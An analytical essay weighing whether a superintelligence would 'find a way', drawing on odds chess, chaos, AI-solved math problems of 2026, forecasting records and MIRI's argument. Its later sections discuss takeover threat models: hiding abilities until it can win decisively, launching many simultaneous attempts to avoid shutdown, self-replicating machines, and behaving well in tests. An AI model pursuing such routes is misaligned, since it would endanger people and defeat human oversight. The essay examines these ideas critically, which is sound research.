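| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3+1 | Lost 20–14 | 41% | Leela Chess Zero, 2026 |

Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he lost the knight match. He scored 12.5%, while other top-50 players had scored 4%. In the queen-for-knight challenge, grandmasters and international masters (the title below grandmaster) played more than 400 games at 3+1, and only Xiong won more games than he lost.

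Human players do much better against Leela at piece odds when they have more time. Leela Chess Zero estimates that top players are about 600 rating points stronger against rook odds with 90 minutes than with three. At knight odds, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading 4–3 with one game left in a slow match, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Leela's score was still a surprise, because an international master had given it only a very slim chance of winning a game.

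The forum estimate for a missing queen was therefore much too low for fast games. By late 2025, a human needed to be near international master strength (roughly 2400) to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz, where games last a few minutes. A grandmaster rated 2500 would score about 64%, not 99.7%. The estimate may be close for slow games. If the 600-point difference also applied at queen odds, the break-even rating would be about 1800, and the grandmaster would score about 98%. That is a guess, because the Jerusalem event included no games at queen odds.

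One problem with the estimate was that it valued each pawn at 200 rating points regardless of how strong the players were. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela odds programs, thinks a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is around international master level, but only about 50 between typical eight-year-olds, because they often lose pieces anyway.

Online results may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing play on. Many also try to play as fast as Leela and make more mistakes. The Jerusalem results are more reliable because the organisers offered prize money and could rule out cheating.

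Skill can't make up for every handicap. A commenter on the same post, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life, beat Leela after about nine tries when it started without its bishops and knights. And a player with only a king can never win, however skilled, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

### Where the comparison with chess may fail

A superintelligence has no rating, because nobody has built one. Stockfish's rating was also a poor guide once it played without its queen, although the board, rules and program were the same. A forecaster who expects a superintelligence to win from a weak starting position needs evidence about unequal contests. The Leela results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the size of the handicap and how long the opponent has to think.

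Even in an equal contest, a strong record can hide a weakness. A commenter on the AlphaZero post points out that humans have beaten top programs at the board game Go without a handicap, by copying the style of another program that researchers had trained to find such a weakness. The Go programs had earned their excellent records against opponents who didn't play that way.

The real world also has far more possible moves than chess. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) contrasts narrow domains, where people can search all the options, with rich ones, where they can't. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses could only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. In a rich domain, a more capable agent might use facts that nobody else knows. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but wouldn't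 recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution.

In a comment on the AlphaZero post, Yudkowsky argued that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in complicated and poorly understood domains. On a scale from simple to complicated, he placed chess most of the way towards noughts and crosses. He put a war between twenty-first-century Russia and the eleventh-century world at the complicated end, and said Russia would easily win with tanks. Another commenter replied that Russia's victory is obvious only if it brings its whole economy, and that two hundred people with only modern knowledge might not conquer anyone. The commenter also thought that extra intelligence might stop helping sooner in a complicated world.

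The reply about the economy is a good one because, as Yudkowsky noted, the two populations are the same species, so the tanks come from centuries of accumulated knowledge and industry. The example shows how valuable better options are, but not how quickly a very intelligent newcomer could acquire them. Having more options also doesn't guarantee that any of them leads to the goal, however well the agent searches.

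Chess players can see the whole board, but much of the real world is hidden. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argues that secrets, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side in a conflict, although the other side's advantage in resources could be far greater than a queen. Hidden facts can also hold the more intelligent side back, because calculation alone can find a winning chess move but can't replace a measurement that nobody has made.

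### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Some things may be impossible to predict far ahead, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) illustrates this with a ball bouncing between three discs on a frictionless table. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 cm.

Imagine two possible paths for the ball, side by side and a tiny distance *b* apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference is an angle of at least *b*/*R*, and the bounce doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, the paths are at least this far apart:

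2*Lb*/*R* = 5*b*

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by about five. If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is 5¹² times as large, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about four bounces to the prediction, and quantum mechanics prevents measurements much finer than the width of an atom. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) give weather as another example of chaos, the rapid growth of small uncertainties. After about ten days, detailed weather forecasts do worse than historical averages. They conclude that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems, though it may still be possible to predict the systems' statistics. For example, a superintelligence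 could know how often it rains in June even if it didn't know whether it would rain on a particular day next June.

Heninger admits that some people are very good at pinball. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it, so they mostly avoid the discs. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, one commenter says this defeats the argument about skill, because controlling a system doesn't require predicting it far ahead if fast corrections can make up for poor forecasts. Machines already control the chaotic plasma in experimental fusion reactors this way.

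Corrections can keep the error small. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and place it to within a millimetre. With the same numbers as before, the error would grow to about five millimetres by the next disc, small enough that the ball would still hit it, and another nudge would bring the error back to one millimetre. The player could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely without looking more than one bounce ahead. The friend driving to the airport also corrects along the way, taking another street when one is closed, so the passenger can be more confident of arriving than of any particular route.

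Corrections work only if the agent can see errors in time and has a way to fix them. A pinball player normally can't touch the ball between the discs, and a researcher testing a treatment for ageing may wait years to learn that it has failed.

An agent might also ignore the rules. The same commenter suggests moving the ball with magnets, opening the back of the machine, or faking the high score. Another writes that a true superintelligence "would find a way to cheat", which is a prediction without a pathway. The magnet suggestion is more persuasive because someone can check whether it would work.

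*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the chaos argument would also rule out successful human planning, yet humans live among chaotic systems and still make successful plans. Chaos would be a serious limit only if people had already found nearly everything that is predictable, and the post argues that there is no good reason to believe they have. This is a fair reply to the claim that chaos limits superintelligence in general, but a particular goal might still depend on something that nobody can predict or control.

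Another commenter in the pinball discussion says that an AI doesn't need to beat physics, only humans. That distinction also applies to the odds games, where Leela usually starts from positions that a perfect opponent would win and recovers because humans make mistakes. In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, beat it at rook odds, and some players with more than 90% lost. An AI researching ageing would have no opponent whose mistakes could help it in this way.

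## Open problems that AI solved where no route was known

In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve for decades, using approaches nobody had published. These results are the most direct test so far of the prediction that "AI will find a way", because some people had made that prediction, and others had dismissed it, before anyone knew the answer. Unsolved mathematical problems also test a solver in a way that chess can't, because there is no opponent who might blunder.

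### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good estimate of how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that, if true, limits how far the actual count can be from the estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute later made the hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

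On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the mathematics and then steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, but it doesn't show that Claude would have found it alone.

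Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how volunteers certified it within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the whole argument, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof.

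*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists some of these checks. One independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the entire proof.

Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. Mathematicians had a pathway with every step checked before they properly understood it. That is rare in other fields, where people usually have to understand a plan, or try it, to find out whether it works.

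### Two problems that were supposed to be slow

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 2, 5, the numbers −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Researchers had found slightly faster methods, but none that lowered the exponents 2 and 3.

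Many computer scientists came to believe that no algorithm could solve 3SUM in substantially fewer than *n*^2 steps, or APSP in substantially fewer than *n*^3. They used these beliefs, known as the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, to argue that many other problems must be slow to solve too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their methods take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for APSP when the inputs are whole numbers of reasonable size.

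Claude discovered the algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee investigating open problems in cryptography had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and extended it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

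This case tests "AI will find a way" more directly than the Riemann proof does, because nobody steered the search. But nobody had predicted this particular result either, and calculating a success rate would require a count of similar sessions that produced nothing.

To illustrate the algorithm, suppose there are *N* hosts, *N* guests and a much smaller number of languages, *D*, and you want to know which host–guest pairs on a long list share a language. You could take the pairs one at a time and go through the languages for each. Or you could use a fast method of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) to check every possible pair at once, which takes about *N*² steps even if you only need some of them.

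The new algorithm starts from a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly splits the big calculation into smaller ones, forming a tree. Claude's algorithm skips any branch that contributes only to pairs that weren't requested. Each answer needs many branches, but the requested answers turn out to share most of them, so the total falls below *N*² by a small power of *D*. Computer scientists already knew how to turn 3SUM and APSP into problems like the one about languages, so the saving carried over to both.

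### What decades of failure had shown

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed the 3SUM hypothesis and others like it. His first reason for believing the 3SUM hypothesis was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method. "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting," he wrote. He also had a hunch that the hypothesis was true, and he wished a deeper theorem supported it.

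The long failure to find a faster method looked like strong evidence partly because so many problems were linked. Gasarch counted 15 to 20 that are equivalent to 3SUM, so a faster method for any one of them would have given a faster method for all, and anyone who failed on one had in effect failed on all of them. By the failed-search formula, though, these failures count for less if most of the researchers were trying similar ideas, as they probably were.

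Alman and Vassilevska Williams had come close. They say in a footnote that they had tried approaches like Claude's with other matrix identities (the small formulas that such methods apply repeatedly), without success. Coppersmith's method uses an identity due to Arnold Schönhage that happens to have the right properties. Both the method and the identity had been in the literature for more than 40 years, but nobody had made the idea of skipping branches work with them.

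Suppose a forecaster was unsure how good the human search was, and gave equal chances to a strong search (*d* = 0.9), which misses an existing method 10% of the time, and a weak one (*d* = 0.2), which misses it 80% of the time. Learning that a method existed and that everyone had missed it should raise the forecaster's probability that the search was weak from 50% to about 89%.

Besides failing to beat *n*² for 3SUM, researchers had proved that certain restricted kinds of algorithm can't do it, but Claude's algorithm isn't one of those kinds. Other evidence pointed the opposite way. In 2016, for example, researchers showed that someone given a suitable proof of the answer to a 3SUM problem can check it in about *n*^1.5 steps. This doesn't provide a fast way to find the answer, but it might have made people less sure that *n*² was a natural limit.

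Alman and Vassilevska Williams pointed out that nobody had found similar shortcuts for satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, so they thought refuting the hypotheses about it might need other techniques. In the same month, OpenAI announced a method for 3SAT, a version of this problem, that takes less than exponential time. This refuted the exponential time hypothesis, another of Gasarch's favourites.

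Some of the experts' beliefs were correct. Gasarch notes that another of his favourite hypotheses, the Unique Games Conjecture, was proved true, which left him with one right out of four. Mathematicians had also mostly believed the Riemann hypothesis, partly because nobody had found a counterexample, and they were right. These few famous cases can't establish how often such beliefs are wrong, but they show that a long failed search can mislead an entire field.

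### How small the gain was

A 3SUM algorithm that takes *n*^1.9992 steps instead of *n*² reduces the number of steps by a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2%. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These figures overstate the savings because they ignore the new method's fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

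Any fixed saving in the exponent, however small, is enough to refute the hypothesis. Similarly, a drug that added one week to everybody's life would refute the claim that nothing can extend it, but would not let people live for 1,400 years. People who say that AI will find a solution seldom say how good that solution has to be.

The exponents will probably fall further. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say their exponents can certainly be improved, and they left out some better but more complicated versions. Gasarch suggests replacing the old hypothesis with a new one, that nobody can get below *n*^1.5, though he jokes that an AI will eventually get slightly below it.

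### 372 out of about 4,000

The Riemann and 3SUM results are famous successes, but one release in October 2026 also provides a rough count of failures. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group counts as one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9%.

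The results took little work by the standards of mathematical research. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

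The 9% is one model's success rate at solving problems, based on one fairly short attempt at each problem on one list. A list of easier problems would have produced a higher rate, and counting only complete solutions would produce a lower one. The rate is also hard to compare with a human one, because the list included only problems that no one had solved, which makes the human rate zero by definition.

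The rate also doesn't show how many of the problems AI could solve. Suppose that today's methods could reach a solution to half of the 4,000. The model then solved 372 of those 2,000, or about 19%. When it fails on a problem, the chance that a reachable solution exists falls only from 50% to about 45%, so the failure is a weak reason to give up on that problem.

More attempts would presumably solve more problems, but the 9% success rate doesn't show how many more. If every attempt had an independent 9% chance of success on every problem, ten attempts would solve about 61% of them. If the model solved the easiest 9% and the rest are too hard for it, ten attempts would solve hardly any more than one did.

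A prediction that AI will solve a particular hard problem is less likely to be right than a prediction that it will solve some hard problems. Before the release, someone could have correctly predicted that the model would make progress on some of the 4,000 problems, but the same prediction about one problem picked at random would have had about a one in 11 chance of being right. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will cure ageing is also picking the problem in advance. A superintelligence would be a much better solver than this model, but a forecaster who cites the successes of 2026 should start from the rate for all the problems and then argue for raising it.

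### How the forecasters did

Very few people expected AI to solve any of the Millennium problems by 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem like these in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

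Todd, who was among the optimists, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers, by the end of 2026. The best score had already reached 94% by September. According to Todd, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic.

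Other forecasts overshot. In April 2025 a group of researchers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario and found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd puts it at 70–90%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades some of the most prominent predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

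| Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
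| Score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025 (survey of forecasters) | 81% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion by June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Reached by October 2025 | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk) | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI writing 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei) | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |

As with Kurzweil's predictions, the verdict depends on how the grader treats forecasts that come true late. Todd thinks that anyone who took company leaders' six-month forecasts to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. AI Forecast Ledger counts a missed deadline as a miss.

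### Trends against missing mechanisms

Many of the forecasts in the table continue a trend. Todd says that his early ones were too low because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often split the difference between the old pace and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curve. The same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Someone who makes this mistake will expect slow progress until scores shoot up.

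Sceptics have more often argued that AI lacks something it would need. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's coming progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that language models lack the machinery for reliable reasoning, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd reasoned similarly. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium problems by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Nobody could say how a language model would cross that gap, but this was weak evidence that no mechanism existed, because nobody understood the models well enough to know what they couldn't do.

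The same kind of argument has failed in business. In November 2024 the technology critic Ed Zitron, who didn't see where more growth would come from, said that the big technology companies no longer really knew how to grow and called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu points out in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

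In these examples, people who followed trends mostly got the timing wrong, in both directions, while people who argued from the lack of a known mechanism were wrong about whether something would happen at all. That favours trends, but less than it seems to, because Todd and Luu chose which forecasts to write about. Events given a 7% chance should also happen about one time in 14, so a single one happening is weak evidence against the forecaster. Sceptics also beat the optimists on several predictions that AI Forecast Ledger has settled, such as the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same questions in advance and score every answer.

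### Why mathematics may be a special case

Because proofs are easy to check, a low success rate is much less of a problem. If an AI has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, 500 independent attempts give it a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and a checker like Lean can reject the wrong ones without a person reading them. The AI also needs no laboratory. Everything required to prove the Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms mathematicians already had, whereas Szilard could not have got his chain reaction without somebody bombarding uranium and measuring what came out.

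AI does worse on work that has no automatic checker, even when the work needs no experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two versions of Claude did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious handicap when a model has to judge its own success.

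The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as the human professional did. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model fell short on most of the projects, in the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison isn't exact, because the 3SUM algorithm and OpenAI's 372 groups of results came from models that the public can't use, and those might do better on freelance work too.

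Scores on the index have risen steeply. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anyone who concluded then that AI lacked what such work requires would have repeated the sceptics' mistake. The lack of an easy way to check the work seems to slow AI's progress on these tasks but not stop it.

Experiments are a harder limit because a better solver can't always speed them up. If each of the 500 attempts in the earlier example were a ten-year trial of an ageing treatment, and researchers could run 20 at a time, the trials would take 250 years. An AI could shorten this by choosing better treatments to try or by finding an early sign of whether a treatment is working, but researchers couldn't rely on that sign until some trials had shown it was accurate.

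## The argument that a superintelligence would find a way to defeat humanity

Many people who worry about AI believe that a superintelligence could defeat humanity if it tried, although nobody can say how. This belief is one premise in a longer argument, and people who reject the argument often object to a different premise.

### The premises

Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI defends the same conclusion in *The Problem*, which Rob Bensinger mainly wrote and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed. The argument has five main premises:

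1. Unless governments stop them, developers will build a superintelligence.
2. It will pursue its goals persistently and work around obstacles.
3. Its goals will differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. Most such goals will give it reasons to take resources that humans need, and to remove humans as possible rivals.
5. It will be able to do this.

The second, third and fourth premises concern motive. MIRI argues that a system has to keep pursuing a goal to finish long, difficult projects, and that today's training methods shape what an AI does but don't reliably control its goals. You can doubt all of this and still accept the fifth premise, just as you can believe a locksmith could get into your house without expecting him to rob you.

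The investor Marc Andreessen mainly rejects the premises about motive. In a 2023 essay for a16z, his venture capital firm, he writes that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. But the chess program Stockfish isn't alive either, and it still selects moves that make it more likely to win.

The fifth premise is the one that lacks a pathway. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument similarly. In its last step, a superintelligence would be so much better than people at planning, remembering and persuading that people would find it virtually impossible to regain control. These advantages are all mental, so the step also needs the premise that mental advantages would be enough to beat opponents who start with the factories, the power stations and the armies.

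MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If the route described by the five premises were the only one to extinction, each premise would need a probability above 90%, given the ones before it, to support that estimate. If those five probabilities were equal, each would need to be about 98%. Someone who is certain of the first four premises but gives the fifth only a 30% chance should put extinction by this route at 30%.

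### Why the argument names no single method

MIRI does not predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, for roughly the same reason an amateur would not predict a chess program's moves. It says people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still have thought of only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. It also expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could win decisively.

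A case that rested on one scenario would also be weaker, because any detailed scenario is less probable than the general claim, and critics who found a flaw in the scenario might think they had refuted the claim.

The argument still needs examples of how a superintelligence could win, because it can't find a way if none exists. MIRI suggests tiny machines or engineered microorganisms that copy themselves, and an industry that grows so fast that its waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable. Something that weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, would grow to more than a tonne after 60 doublings, which would take two and a half days at one doubling an hour. Bacteria show that this kind of copying is possible, but also that it is limited, since they soon run out of food. Drexler and Smalley argued about whether anyone could build much more capable machines on the same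 scale.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Critch and Tsimerman hope that publishing these scenarios will build support for prevention, which is a good reason to publish them but doesn't make them more likely.

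MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once, and that only one has to work. How much this helps depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting people, who then shut the system down for good. If the system makes one attempt after another, its overall chance of success is only about 18%. If it launches 20 independent attempts at the same moment, its chance is about 88%. But the attempts might not be independent, since they could all rely on the same computers or electricity supply.

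With no method specified, the fifth premise relies mostly on AI's track record. MIRI notes that in about a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest, and says that computers usually pass human ability soon after they reach it. This is good evidence that AI won't stop at the human level, but weaker evidence that it would defeat humanity, because both players in Go have the same resources and follow the same rules.

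### Intelligence against everything else

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that humans owe their power to individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from thousands of years of shared discoveries and from living among people who trade and cooperate.

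By the same reasoning, an AI somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive, joined the project, but it still needed the work of all the others.

MIRI has an answer to this, because it pictures a nation of brilliant scientists rather than one clever individual. Thinking 10,000 times as fast as people do, they would fit nearly 200 years of thinking into a week. Grace herself expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing what humanity already knows and at coordinating with one another. She thinks AIs with slightly more total ability than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs with the ability of a million human civilisations probably could. So the two sides disagree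 more about how much intelligence there will be, and how suddenly it will arrive, than about whether enough of it would win.

Grace also points out that people gain power through money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and that an AI might have little of any of these. Among humans, intelligence alone doesn't seem to overwhelm such advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This comparison may understate the effect of a much larger gap in intelligence. It also involves people who mostly follow the same laws, which a superintelligence might not do.

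An AI would also face people with their own AI tools. If both sides get better at persuading and resisting persuasion, or at attacking and defending computer systems, neither may gain much. Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom" and says it varies by task. Noughts and crosses has none, and long-range weather forecasting may have little. But she lists contests among the tasks that probably have plenty, because a player who is already good can still benefit from being slightly better than the opponent. The headroom objection is therefore weaker against a prediction of victory than against a prediction that depends on nature alone.

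She makes a broader objection by replacing "AI" with "corporations" throughout the argument. Companies pursue goals that don't quite match human ones, they seek power, and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. Defenders can reply that companies consist of people, who would refuse to take part. That is a reasonable answer, but the argument then depends on AI not needing human cooperation, which its defenders have to show.

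Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Her objections are strongest when the threat is a single system only slightly more capable than people, and weakest when it is a very large number of systems that already run much of the economy.

### How fast its abilities could grow

A sudden defeat would probably require AI to become far more capable before people could react. Some writers expect an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, using its new abilities to make each further improvement. In one of Bostrom's models, cited by Thorstad, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months. It reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, when the model's curve approaches infinity.

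In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has supported such growth assumptions well enough. He thinks the prediction of an intelligence explosion is so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, though he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible. He compares it with a famous model from 1960, in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing in the same way. It is now 2026, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

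One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only by spending much more on research, because the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18. He thinks an AI would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking.

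Another reason is that the slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed. Suppose thinking takes up 90% of the time needed to develop a new machine, and building and testing take up the other 10%. Thinking 10,000 times as fast would make the whole process only about ten times as fast. For the process to go 1,000 times as fast, building and testing would have to take up less than 0.1% of the original time.

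MIRI expects a superintelligence to need fewer tests. Google's programmers can try several designs in a day, it says, while the designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because every real test is slow and expensive. A superintelligence could approach every problem as the probe designers do. This is a sensible answer for machines that rely on well-understood physics, but it is less convincing for anything that depends on facts nobody has measured, since a simulation can include only what its designers know.

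Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. For example, computer scientists have used exponentially more computing power on chess and Go, but the programs' Elo ratings have risen only roughly linearly. But every 400 Elo points a program gains multiply its odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds. The odds are probably more relevant than the ratings to whether an AI could defeat humanity.

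AI has also improved faster in the past two years than nearly all forecasters expected, so there is little sign that progress is already slowing. But Thorstad objects to the claim that growth will continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, and two years of fast progress don't show that this will happen.

Even if he is right, an AI could still defeat humanity slowly. Companies could run millions of copies of a moderately superhuman system without an intelligence explosion, and those copies could gradually take over more of the work and decisions. His argument mainly makes a sudden defeat less likely, and a slow one would give people more chances to notice and respond.

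### What would count against the claim

Andreessen also objects that the fear of AI isn't scientific. In his a16z essay, he asks, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and complains that the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!" He has a point, because ruling out a list of ways a superintelligence could defeat humanity doesn't disprove the claim that some other way exists.

But evidence can still make the claim less probable. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, made up of a 20% chance that at least one of the methods anyone has described would work and a 40% chance that only some other method would. If engineers then show that none of the described methods would work, the person's estimate should fall to 50%. It should fall further if the unknown methods would probably run into the same obstacles. Someone whose estimate doesn't change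 wasn't relying on the examples, and should say what the estimate is based on.

MIRI argues that an AI could behave well until it had a real chance to take over, so good behaviour in a test proves little, and the only complete test would be to give it that chance. This is a serious problem for testing, but observations can still provide some evidence. If catching an AI in a dangerous deception would make someone more worried, then failing to catch one should make them at least slightly less worried.

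For example, suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A test would flag a dangerous system 30% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. If the system passes, their probability that it is dangerous should fall from 50% to about 42%.

People can also test parts of the claim about ability without handing power to an AI. Several observations would count against it:

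- **Physical research stays slow.** AIs might do most of the thinking in laboratories for years while new machines took almost as long to arrive as before. That would suggest that building and testing are the bottleneck.
- **New designs keep failing at first.** If capable AIs still need many prototypes for unfamiliar machines, they are not treating everything like a space probe.
- **AI's work doesn't give it power of its own.** Grace describes a world in which AIs outdo the best human scientists, but everyone can buy the results and the money goes to the systems' owners.
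- **Extra ability stops helping the weaker side.** In contests where one side has much less material, more capable systems might eventually do no better than less capable ones.

A defender could respond to each of these that the systems weren't yet superintelligent. That may be true the first time. But if the definition keeps changing so that no existing system can count against the claim, people can no longer check the claim beforehand. Defenders could avoid this by saying in advance what they expect from systems just below the threshold.

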